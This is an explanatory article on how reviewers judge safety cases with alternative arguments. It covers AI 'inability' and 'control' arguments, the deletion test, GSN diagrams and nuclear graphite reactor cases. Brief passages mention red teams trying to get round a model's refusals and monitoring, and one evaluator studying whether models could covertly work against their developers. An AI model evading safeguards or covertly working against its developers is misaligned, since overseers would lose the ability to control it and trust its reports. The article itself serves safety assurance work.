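# How Independent Reviewers Assess Safety Cases That Offer Several Alternative Arguments

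## Safety cases, their reviewers and alternative arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Whoever builds or runs the system writes the case, and reviewers judge whether it justifies its conclusion. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, military aircraft and railways for decades, and since 2024 AI researchers and companies have been adapting the practice to the most capable AI models. Some cases contain several arguments for the same conclusion, each intended to be sufficient on its own. Reviewers of such a case can agree that the system is safe but disagree about which arguments show it.

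The top claim is the conclusion that the whole safety case has to establish. An argument is the evidence, assumptions and reasoning that together support a claim. An assumption is something that must be true for the argument to work but that the argument itself does not establish. For example, the claim might be that a lift will not fall, and the evidence might be a test in which a sample of the cable held ten times the heaviest load. The reasoning is that a cable with that much spare strength will not snap in ordinary use. One assumption is that the cable in the shaft is as good as the sample.

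### Origins in engineering

Britain formally introduced the safety case in 1965, for its nuclear industry, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). It extended the practice to its railways by regulation in 1994. The UK Ministry of Defence also uses safety cases, and its definition requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use under stated conditions. A case for flying an aircraft on peacetime patrols therefore doesn't cover flying it in combat. Regulators who work this way set a goal and let the operator decide how to show that it will meet the goal, whereas a prescriptive standard fixes the method in advance. This leaves the operator free to offer more than one argument.

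A safety case can also fail by merely rubber-stamping a decision, which Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety". Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" so that reviewers would concentrate on how the system might fail. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for AI, suggests that regulators read both a safety case and a risk case written by independent experts. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence examined and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them.

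Their larger complaint about AI safety cases is that developers write them at the end. An aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and the tests before release are one step among many. In much of the AI literature, by contrast, the justification for a release is that the developer failed to find problems in the finished model. Some of this may be changing. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". By mid-November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

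### One claim and two arguments

Suppose a developer wants to release a new AI model. Its top claim is that the model adds no significant risk of catastrophic misuse, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The word "adds" matters because Clymer and colleagues count a catastrophe against an AI system only if it would have been unlikely without that system. A model that offers no more help than a good library would therefore satisfy the claim.

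The developer gives two arguments:

- **Argument A:** the model lacks the ability. Even a determined user with an unrestricted copy could not get the help they need.
- **Argument B:** the safeguards would stop misuse anyway. Whatever the model can do, its refusals, the monitoring of its use and the closing of suspicious accounts would keep a malicious user from benefiting.

The developer offers each as sufficient. If A is sound, a reviewer can ignore B, and the other way round.

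Argument A is what Clymer and colleagues call an inability argument. In their account, a red team (specialists who play the attacker) works out how people could cause a catastrophe with the unrestricted model. The team designs proxy tasks, which are tests that any model able to carry out those plans should pass. The developer then trains the model on worked examples of these tasks, so that a failure points to a lack of ability rather than reluctance. If the model still fails, the developer concludes that it could not carry out the real plans either.

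This argument assumes that the training brings out whatever ability the model has, that the model does not gain the ability later while in use, and that the red team is about as inventive as real attackers. Clymer and colleagues expect the last assumption to be hard to defend, because users may combine the model with software the red team never thought of.

Argument B is close to what they call a control argument. The red team does similar work, but with the model's safeguards on, and tries to get round them, so the result depends on the setting as well as the model. If thieves copied the model and ran it on their own machines, B would fail but A would still hold. Further training that made the model much more capable might invalidate A without affecting B.

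Two reviewers now read the case. The first finds the tests in A convincing but expects attackers to get past the safeguards within weeks. The second suspects that the tests missed some of the model's abilities, but has watched the safeguards hold against every attack. Both accept the top claim, on which the release depends, but each is unconvinced by the argument the other relies on. It is therefore unclear whether the case may be accepted. Criminal courts face a similar problem when jurors agree that a defendant is guilty but disagree about how the crime happened.

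Researchers disagree about whether a single argument is enough for an AI safety case. Bowen and colleagues read the Ministry of Defence's 1997 standards as requiring evaluators to confirm only one compelling case. On that reading, a developer could base its argument on the model either before or after safeguards are added, and then stop testing. Bowen and colleagues consider this a weakness of safety cases. Feakins and colleagues call the reading questionable because work on the safety of military equipment continues until the equipment is retired. Their reply addresses when testing may stop, but not whether one good argument would be enough at the time of release.

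Confidence is a reviewer's probability that a claim is true, and doubt is one minus that probability. A reviewer who thinks the top claim is 90% likely to be true has 90% confidence in it and 10% doubt. The acceptance threshold is the minimum confidence in the top claim needed to accept the safety case. If the threshold is 95%, this reviewer should not accept the case.

The threshold for the reviewer's confidence is easy to confuse with a limit on the risk itself. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability that an AI system causes a catastrophe while in use, and they want lower limits for worse catastrophes. A developer could define "no significant risk" as a risk below 0.1%. The reviewer's confidence would then be the probability that the risk is below 0.1%, which is a judgement about both the model and the developer's evidence.

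### The people who review

A team inside the company that did not write the safety case can review it. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team reviewed the company's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the same report from outside and saw an unredacted draft of the internal review. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group made up of company leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

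Outside evaluators work for a different employer from the people who wrote the safety case, but they usually know them. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that people with the necessary expertise will probably have encountered the people they assess. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with company staff and that it has free use of some companies' products. Apart from that free use, it accepts no compensation from AI companies.

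In nuclear power, a regulator makes the final decision on a safety case and can refuse a licence. Clymer and colleagues imagine a regulator or an industry committee in the same role for AI.

Most of these reviewers write a reasoned report and do not vote. Apollo Research, an evaluator now working inside OpenAI, will publish two reports that set out its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. The advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration are an exception because they vote formally, and Clymer and colleagues list the vote among the features that AI regulators might copy. The difference is considerable for a case with alternative arguments. In a report, the first reviewer can accept the top claim because of A and explain the objection to B, whereas a vote would record only that both reviewers accepted the claim.

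### Outside review of AI developers in December 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The companies committed to internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

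On 3 December the companies agreed to deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees will aim to meet by the January deadline to review compliance.

Some evaluators had already arranged to work inside the companies. In mid-September, Anthropic announced that staff of the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like that of employees. Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools. Anthropic gave METR similar access in October, and OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The table draws on Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*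 and on the announcements that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors; Anthropic may require narrow redactions but has no veto over findings |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
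| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within agreed limits on access |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; may not publish results about models that are only in internal use |
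| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; will publish some findings |

METR has since published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. The reviews are dated 20 October and 5 November in METR's list of posts.

OpenAI's arrangements give assessors less than the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In many cases OpenAI approves individual members of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI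 replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

Independent evaluators also have little time. NPR reported that SecureBio had four business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before its release. Independent evaluations often need 20 business days or more, according to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted.

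These limits make the disagreement in the example more likely than it may look. Evaluators specialise in different subjects and see different parts of the evidence. An evaluator allowed to test only the safeguards can vouch for B but has little basis for an opinion on A. A biology specialist with a few days and a copy of the model is in the opposite position. Both could write honest, favourable reports without having examined the same argument.

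### No rule on which arguments reviewers must accept

Neither the accord nor the terms Anthropic and OpenAI have announced for their evaluators contain a rule on which arguments reviewers must agree on. Under the accord, outside auditors will assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). In the example, this mostly falls under argument B, so an auditor could complete the assessment without deciding whether the model lacks the ability, or whether B would be enough without A. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also leaves open the choice of auditor and testing method.

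OpenAI's guidelines for training come closest to a decision rule. Several senior managers should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the training run, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. thezvi's outline in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* names the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist as the people who must approve, and includes a place for dissents. Neither account mentions a requirement that the managers approve for the same reasons, so the run could apparently go ahead even if all three accepted the case on different grounds.

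NPR reported that no law required outside evaluation of AI models when the companies signed the accord, and that the European Union's AI Act only recommended it. Evaluators told NPR that there were no standards for how they work with companies or for what their reports include. The US government finished a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models by 1 August, but the White House would not comment on whether it would release the document, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

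The industry could still set a rule itself. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 2026) reports that the three companies plan to set up their own standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of that reporting, adds that the body would also accredit independent auditors. The companies under review would then help decide who is qualified to review them.

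## Working out how the arguments support the claim

Before judging the arguments in a safety case, a reviewer needs to know how they support the claim. Two arguments for the same claim might each be enough, or the claim might need both. Rejecting one argument leaves the claim unsupported only if it needs both, so a reviewer who misreads the structure can judge all the evidence correctly and still make the wrong decision. Engineers call the arguments "legs", and a multi-legged case supports one claim with two or more different arguments, whether or not each is sufficient alone.

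### Kinds of support

Alternative arguments support the same claim, and the developer offers each as sufficient on its own. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) gives the example of a system that is fit for use because it passed its tests and because its builders formally verified it, meaning they proved mathematically that the program meets its specification. A reviewer with no confidence in the tests still gets some from the proof, but perhaps less than the decision requires. Guiochet and colleagues call arguments "alternative" if they support a claim independently, even if none is sufficient on its own. A reviewer who sees the word in a safety case should find out which meaning the developer intends.

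Complementary arguments each cover part of a claim, so all of them are needed to support it. A typical example is the claim that a system is safe because its engineers have dealt with every hazard. Even an excellent argument about fire doesn't show that they have dealt with flooding.

Arguments are partitioned when they cover parts of the claim that do not overlap, often with one argument per hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, point out that two hazards may need three arguments, with the third covering the case where both occur together. For example, an AI developer that argues separately about biological weapons and cyberattacks would also have to consider an attacker who attempts both. The reviewer has to check the list of parts as well as the arguments, because a missing part leaves the claim unsupported however good the arguments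 for the other parts are.

Complementary arguments can also form a sequence. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example from Barrett and colleagues, in which a company claims that it would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The company would have to detect a new kind of cyberattack within a day, revise the safety case within five days and take the system offline within one more day. The claim needs all three steps, and each step matters only if the earlier ones succeeded.

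A contained argument removes only doubts that another argument already removes. In the running example, argument A relies on the model failing the proxy tasks even after training on them. If the developer added a leg saying that the model also failed a sample of the same tasks before that training, it would add no support. Bloomfield and Rushby see no use in contained arguments themselves, but they think it can be useful to treat two arguments as if one contained the other, as a cautious estimate when nobody can show that the two are independent.

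Some cases have a main argument and a backup. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, found this structure in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's 2001 rules for air traffic software. The main argument may be complicated, while the backup is deliberately simple and only has to compensate for serious weaknesses in the main one. An AI developer might back up argument A by restricting the model to a few hundred vetted customers. The restriction might not meet the threshold alone, but it would reduce the risk if the tests had missed something.

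Bloomfield and Littlewood also describe argument legs that use the same evidence and differ only in who analyses it. Using separate teams protects against an analyst's mistake but not against bad evidence.

### The deletion test

If a developer calls two arguments alternatives, the reviewer can check this with a deletion test. The reviewer removes one argument, along with any evidence that only it uses, and assesses whether confidence in the top claim still meets the acceptance threshold. The reviewer then restores that argument and removes the other. If confidence meets the threshold both times, each argument is sufficient on its own. An argument is load-bearing if removing it lowers confidence below the threshold.

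The table applies the test to argument A, about the model's ability, and argument B, about the safeguards, using invented figures and a threshold of 95%. The combined figures depend on how much the two arguments have in common.

| Reviewer's opinion | Confidence from A alone | Confidence from B alone | Confidence from both | Load-bearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the ability tests, doubts the safeguards | 97% | 60% | 98% | A |
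| Trusts the safeguards, doubts the ability tests | 60% | 97% | 98% | B |
| Finds both fairly good | 90% | 90% | 98% | A and B |
| Finds both very good | 96% | 96% | 99% | Neither |

All four reviewers can accept the top claim, but only the one who finds both arguments very good agrees with the developer that either is enough on its own. The reviewer who finds both fairly good needs the two together, and so should accept the top claim but reject the statement that each argument is sufficient.

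The difference matters when circumstances change, for example if someone publishes a reliable way to bypass the safeguards a month after release. The reviewer who trusts the ability tests would have no reason to withdraw approval, nor would the one who found both arguments very good, but the other two reviewers would.

The result also depends on the exact wording of the claim. If the top claim covers stolen copies of the model, B is not an alternative to A, because B fails for those copies. A might still be sufficient without B. The developer could narrow the claim to cover only use through its own service, or extend B with an argument that thieves could not obtain the model.

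Removing an argument is different from discovering that it is wrong. Bloomfield and Littlewood consider software that shuts down a plant in an emergency, supported by a proof that it has no faults and by a statistical test. If the software responds correctly to 4,603 realistic demands, the test gives 99% confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand demands. Removing the test leaves the proof intact, but a failure during the test shows that the software has a fault, which reduces confidence in the proof to zero.

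Even with that one failure, the test supports the original claim with the same 99% confidence if it also includes 6,635 successful demands. So if testing finds a fault of the kind the proof excludes, the proof fails, but the tests can still support the claim.

A reviewer of the AI case should ask both questions about argument A. If the developer had never run the ability tests, argument B would be just as strong. If the tests had shown that the model could help build a weapon, attackers would have more to gain from defeating the safeguards, so the reviewer might reasonably trust B less.

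### How diagrams can hide the difference

Developers often present a safety case as a diagram. One common system is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The current rules are in the *GSN Community Standard* (2021), from a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional body. In a GSN diagram, rectangles contain claims and circles refer to evidence. Parallelograms contain strategies, which describe how the claims below support the claim above.

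Suppose the developer draws the top claim with two strategies beneath it, one leading to argument A and the other to argument B. Under the standard, "both lines of argument are required", although a reader could easily take them as two routes to the same conclusion. When two claims or two pieces of evidence support one claim without strategies, SCSC likewise treats the connecting lines as an "indivisible combination". A developer who uses either layout to show alternatives will therefore have drawn a diagram that requires both.

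GSN has a symbol for choice, a solid diamond with an optional label such as "1 of 3". SCSC (2021) listed an explicit definition of choice among the changes in version 3. But the diamond belongs to an extension for patterns, which are reusable templates for arguments. Someone who builds a case from a pattern chooses a branch and normally has to remove the diamond before delivering the case. The standard permits one exception, when the writer delivers the template with the data needed to fill it in. So neither the diamond, which lets the writer choose what to argue, nor any core GSN symbol lets the reviewer choose which argument to accept.

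McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024) make a similar distinction in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*. A writer deciding how to support a claim might choose among a laboratory test, a computer simulation and expert opinion. Once the writer has built the argument, confidence in the conclusion depends on confidence in every premise.

The other common notation consists of claims, arguments and evidence. *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, describes no special mark for a choice in this notation. The argument element explains how the evidence leads to the claim, so the developer can write there that either of two items is enough. The text of a GSN strategy could contain the same explanation.

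Guiochet and colleagues annotate the GSN diagram with the type of argument in each branch before they calculate anything. They also allow for mixtures of types. For example, the top claim might need at least one of two alternative arguments, A or B, as well as evidence that the released model is the one the developer tested. A reviewer who receives a diagram without annotations can rewrite each branch as a sentence with "and" or "or" and ask the developer to confirm the wording.

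### The dispute over "any of these"

Researchers disagree about whether a reviewer may reject one argument and accept the claim because of the other. Guiochet and colleagues, Ayoub and colleagues, and Cyra and Górski, whose methods Bloomfield and Rushby review, treat alternative arguments as a separate type. Their main reason is that losing confidence in one argument has a different effect when the claim needs all of the arguments, so a single rule would be wrong for one of the two types. A separate proof still supports the claim if a reviewer loses all confidence in the tests, but when each argument covers a different hazard, the others cannot replace a failed argument about a serious one.

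Bloomfield and Rushby disagree with authors who would treat two arguments for the same claim as an "or", on the principle that "if you don't like one subcase, you can use the other". Their example is a claim that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning leftover instructions that should never run but that a fault might activate. The tests do not quite cover the whole program, so the developer adds static analysis, which examines the code without running it. In their view, testing and static analysis eliminate different concerns about the claim, so the reviewer may accept it only after finding both arguments sound. The second argument increases confidence in the claim but is not enough to support it if the first fails.

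One reason is the order in which reviewers assess a case. They first look for defeaters, which are specific reasons an argument might fail even though its evidence looks good. They then check that the argument is logically sound, and only afterwards estimate confidence in it. If an argument fails either check, reviewers don't estimate confidence in it, and they pause the assessment while the developer corrects the case.

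This order protects against a known problem with numerical methods. Graydon and Holloway, who examined 12 of them, imagined a claim with many supporting claims, all but one of them strong. Most of the methods give high confidence in the overall claim because the strong supporting claims outweigh the weak one. If the weak one is an uncontrolled hazard, that confidence is dangerously wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby avoid this by requiring every supporting claim to be sound first. The problem is less worrying for real alternatives, because a weak argument doesn't weaken the others. But a reviewer who mistakes complementary arguments for alternatives would make the same mistake of letting strong arguments outweigh a weak one that the claim depends on.

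Bloomfield and Littlewood give another reason in their earlier paper. They compare a two-legged argument to a safety system with two channels, either of which can shut the plant down. On this model, the reviewer rejects the claim if either leg fails, which makes false claims less likely to get through but also causes more true claims to be rejected. Accepting the claim if either leg succeeds has the opposite effect. A developer could then submit several mediocre arguments in the hope that the reviewer would accept one of them.

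Suppose, however, that argument A is sound and meets the threshold by itself. Under the strict rule, adding a weak argument B makes the case unacceptable, although the evidence for safety is no worse than before. Developers would have a reason to leave out additional arguments that might have been useful. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's method, the developer can fix the case by replacing or reinforcing the inadequate evidence. The developer could presumably also withdraw B and resubmit the case with A alone. A would then have to pass unaided, as the deletion test requires.

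The two sides disagree less about the calculation than about the logic. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that they require both arguments to be sound but calculate confidence with a formula that logicians associate with "or". They also allow a single claim to contain an "or", so a developer could claim that "the model lacks the ability, or the safeguards would stop misuse". That claim is true if either half is true, and a reviewer could be confident in it without being sure which half is true.

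The two reviewers in the running example each find only one argument convincing. Both could accept the case if the arguments count as alternatives, but under Bloomfield and Rushby's rule neither could accept it as it stands.

The second result seems right when the developer has offered each argument as sufficient and the reviewer has confirmed that one of them is. If a model demonstrably cannot help with a weapon, it would be strange to reject it because its refusals are easy to get round. But the reviewer should keep a useful part of the strict rule and find out why the rejected argument failed before accepting the other, because the same cause might affect both. The developer should also state plainly in the final case that it no longer depends on the rejected argument.

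### Software and railway rules

In most established examples of multi-legged safety cases, the legs are not strictly alternatives. The safety case for Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, had to show how likely the software in the reactor's emergency shutdown system was to fail when needed. According to Bloomfield and Littlewood, one leg used indirect evidence about the quality of the design process, and the other evaluated the finished system directly with static analysis and operational testing. Direct evaluation could cast doubt on the first leg, since a badly flawed program is evidence against the process that produced it, but evidence of a good process could not make up for flaws in the program.

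Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has a general rule for such software with the same two parts. Under the 2014 edition of its safety principles, the operator needs both "production excellence", which means good practice at every stage from specification to commissioning, and independent confidence-building, which means a thorough assessment of the finished system by people who did not build it. If inspectors find a weakness in production, the operator has to compensate with measures aimed at that weakness, and cannot rely on good test results alone.

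The Ministry of Defence's Standard 00-55, on safety-critical software, paired logical proof with statistical testing. A proof can show that the software is completely free of some class of faults, while testing supports a claim about the probability of failure. If the target is fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands, only the testing addresses it directly. Bloomfield and Littlewood suggest that tests might give 99% confidence in that target and that the proof might raise that confidence further. In principle, then, extensive enough tests could support the claim without the proof. Such testing is sometimes impractical, which is one reason to want a second argument.

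European Union Regulation 402/2013, which sets out how railway companies assess the risks of significant changes, comes much closer to "any of these". A company may show that the risk from a hazard is acceptable by using one or more of three principles: following established codes of practice, comparing the system with a similar one, or estimating the risk explicitly. The independent assessor may not dictate which. If a code of practice cannot make the risk acceptable, the company uses one of the other two principles to identify further safety measures. The company still has to deal with every hazard, so the case as a whole is partitioned by hazard, with a choice of argument for each.

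### Nuclear reactors with cracked graphite

ONR has also published assessments of real cases with several legs. Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors have cores made of graphite bricks, with channels for the fuel and control rods. The bricks shrink and crack with age. If enough of them cracked, the channels might distort and block the control rods, which operators insert to stop the nuclear reaction.

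ONR's *Graphite Reactor Cores* (2024), a guide for its inspectors, explains that safety cases for these cores usually need several legs. Possible legs include the design, the manufacture, an assessment of the core's present condition, its tolerance of defects, the radiological consequences of defects, monitoring and inspection. A strong leg may offset a weakness elsewhere, but only if the legs are independent, so the inspector has to check whether they share data, assumptions or methods. If, for instance, an analysis of how much damage the core can tolerate uses results from the assessment of its condition, ONR asks for a strong assessment of the condition, a tolerance analysis that allows for the uncertainty in it, or both.

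The guide also allows the operator to rely more on a stronger leg when another is weak, but the stronger leg then needs more support. For example, if limited data undermine the assessment of the core's condition, the operator can depend more on inspections. It should then also show that any deterioration would be gradual, so that the core would not become dangerous before the next inspection. This is more flexible than requiring every leg to be sound and stricter than letting the operator choose one. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, similarly gives an overall balance of safety priority over rigidly satisfying each principle.

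The restart of Reactor 3 at Hunterston B, in Scotland, is an example of this. An inspection in March 2018 found more cracked bricks than the operating limit of 350, though well under the 700 that the existing safety case had shown to be tolerable. The operator, EDF, kept the reactor shut and prepared a new case for about six months of operation. ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7766 Stage Submission 1* (2020) describes the three steps of the new case. EDF first made a cautious prediction of the core's condition at the end of that period. It then argued that the core could do its job with more damage than predicted, up to 1,331 cracked bricks. Finally, it argued that there was a margin between the prediction and this limit.

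These steps are complementary, and both are needed, because the tolerance analysis sets the limit and the prediction indicates whether the core would stay below it. ONR's specialists therefore examined both and found the proposed restart acceptable.

The reactor also had equipment that could have supported an alternative argument. Twelve of its 81 control rods were more flexible than the rest so that they could enter a badly distorted core, and those 12 could shut the reactor down by themselves. A nitrogen system could then keep it shut down. EDF instead argued that all the control rods would go in, and offered the flexible rods and the nitrogen only as defence in depth, meaning extra protection in case the main protection failed. A plant can therefore have a backup system without its safety case containing an alternative argument.

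At Heysham 2 and Torness, whether the operator relied on a backup shutdown system depended on the hazard. ONR's *EC 371321 / 371221 Long Term KWR Cracking Safety Case Graphite Assessment* (2024) records that the operator claimed protection from both the control rods and a secondary shutdown system for ordinary faults, but from the control rods alone for a severe earthquake. A reviewer who rejected the argument about the rods would therefore have had no other argument for shutdown in a severe earthquake.

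ONR's inspector also did something very like a deletion test on one assumption. The operator had calculated how far gaps would open between certain bricks, assuming that creep, the slow deformation of graphite under stress, would limit them. The inspector considered this effect too difficult to validate and gave no credit for it. A colleague then considered the larger gaps expected without creep and concluded that they would not meaningfully reduce the claimed capability of the secondary shutdown system. The inspector could therefore reject the assumption and still accept the case.

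In its assessment of Hunterston B's other reactor, ONR came closest to accepting one argument even though another had failed. Cracked bricks can shed debris, which might partly block the flow of coolant to the fuel. EDF did not show that all the barriers to a release of radioactivity would survive such a blockage. ONR still found enough evidence that the remaining risk was acceptable against its targets, provided that EDF had reduced it as far as was reasonably practicable. It recommended further work for future safety cases because the point at which a blockage would melt the fuel's metal casing was still very uncertain.

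## Testing whether each argument is sufficient alone

A reviewer tests each alternative argument as if the developer had offered no other. The reviewer restates the argument without relying on the others, lists its assumptions, and searches for defeaters. They then decide whether the developer has answered each defeater and compare the remaining doubt with the acceptance threshold.

### Restating the argument and listing its assumptions

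In the running example, argument A has to hold for the model without refusals or monitoring. Restating A this way shows whether it depends on any part of B. Suppose the reviewer worries that a user could retrain the model to make it more capable, and the developer answers that the model runs only on the company's servers, where nobody else can retrain it. That answer relies on a safeguard, so it belongs to B. To support A without it, the developer has to show that even a retrained model would not be capable enough to cause the harm.

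The checklist in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) includes two more faults to look for at this stage. The first is circularity, where an argument assumes its own conclusion, for example by citing a test whose designers assumed that AI systems lack the ability being tested. The second is equivocation, where a word changes meaning within the argument. For example, "uplift", the extra help an attacker gets from a model, might have a stricter meaning in the top claim than in the claims below it.

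Developers make many assumptions when they draw conclusions from what was measured. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, ask them to state the measurement and the conclusion as separate claims, one about "something measured" and one about "something useful". They give an example from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Among the parts it had examined separately, the fuselage had the most bullet holes per square foot and the engines had the fewest. But the figures came only from planes that had returned. Planes with badly damaged engines had presumably crashed, so the statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where the returning planes had the fewest holes.

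In argument A, the developer found that the model failed the proxy tasks even after training on them, and infers that it could not help with a real weapon. This inference holds only if A's three assumptions do, which concern the training, later gains in ability and the red team's inventiveness. The reviewer should add a fourth assumption, that the developer tested the same model it will release.

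### Searching for defeaters

Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds of defeater:

- **Rebutting defeaters** are evidence that the claim is false. A biologist might get the model to solve a step in making a weapon that experts find hard.
- **Undermining defeaters** call the evidence into question. The graders might have marked correct answers as wrong.
- **Undercutting defeaters** accept the evidence but deny that it supports the claim. The proxy tasks might have been harder than the real ones, so that a dangerous model would fail them too.

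Barrett and colleagues recommend that the developer's own team look for defeaters (reasons an argument might fail) first, then colleagues who did not work on the case, and finally outsiders. Outsiders matter because developers want to show that their system is safe, while people trying to find flaws have the opposite bias. Barrett and colleagues cite an external review which found that a missile defence system might launch by accident, a finding that someone involved partly credited to the reviewers' different mindset. One technique for finding defeaters is the pre-mortem, in which people imagine that the safety case has failed and work out the most likely reason. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar and Hunter, 2025) sorts defeaters into seven broad categories, which reviewers can use to check their list.

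It is hard for a reviewer to know when to stop testing an argument. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend continuing until the reviewer is confident that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision. This standard is demanding, and the reviewer must still judge which doubts are credible.

When time is short, the order in which reviewers investigate defeaters also matters. Barrett and colleagues suggest scoring each defeater by adding its probability to the confidence the developer would gain by refuting it, then dividing the sum by the effort of investigating it. In their example, the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.65 but the gains in confidence are only 0.08 and 0.03, so the gains hardly affect the scores. A reviewer who only needs to know whether an argument is sufficient could start with the defeaters that would take it below the threshold.

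Bloomfield and Rushby treat a claim as unsupported while any defeater raised against it is unresolved. If the defeater is right, the developer has to change the argument or the system, unless the flaw is minor enough to accept openly as a residual doubt. If it is wrong, the developer can keep it in the case, along with the refutation, for later reviewers who have the same worry. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard record for each defeater, with its source, the part of the system it affects, the reasons for pursuing or dismissing it, and any remaining risk. They warn that without such records developers could game an audit and project false confidence.

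Researchers disagree about whether refuting a defeater should raise confidence above its original level or only restore it. Under the first view, a developer could raise confidence by listing trivial defeaters and answering them all. When comparing confidence with a threshold, it is safer to count only the doubts that remain.

### Comparing the remaining doubt with the threshold

The table continues the example with invented figures and a threshold of 95%, which allows 5% doubt.

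| Possible defeater of argument A | Developer's answer | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The training did not bring out the model's full ability | The same training recovered an ability that researchers had deliberately hidden in a similar model | 1% |
| Attackers would find a method that the red team missed | A second red team, working separately, found no new method | 2% |
| New software would make the model more capable after release | With the best existing software, the model still fell far short | 1% |

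The probability that at least one of these defeaters is right is at most the sum of the doubts, however the defeaters are related. The sum is 4%, so A gives at least 96% confidence and is sufficient alone, with one percentage point to spare for defeaters that nobody has thought of. Another reviewer might notice that both red teams had the same training and put the doubt about missed methods at 8%, which raises the total to 10%. A then guarantees only 90% confidence, so this reviewer cannot call it sufficient. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a similar procedure, in which an assessor's defeaters become an additional doubt about the claim.

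A reviewer can also reach the threshold mainly because of what they believed beforehand. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend measuring how much the evidence changed the reviewer's mind. One of their measures, which comes from wartime codebreaking, is based on the ratio

P(E | C) / P(E | not C),

where C is the claim and E is the evidence. Multiplying the reviewer's earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose that a model without the ability would fail the proxy tasks 98% of the time, but that a dangerous model would also fail them half the time. The ratio is about 2. A reviewer who was already 92% confident would rise to almost 96% and accept the argument, while one who started at 50% would only reach 66%. If a dangerous model would fail just 4% of the time, the ratio would be 24.5 and the reviewer who started at 50% would reach 96%. Only the better test justifies saying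 that A itself did most of the work.

### Failed evidence and doubtful assumptions

Argument A can fall short when the model fails the proxy tasks, as the developer hoped, but the reviewer doubts that the red team was inventive enough. The reviewer might still have some confidence from A, say 60%, and the developer could raise it by hiring a better red team.

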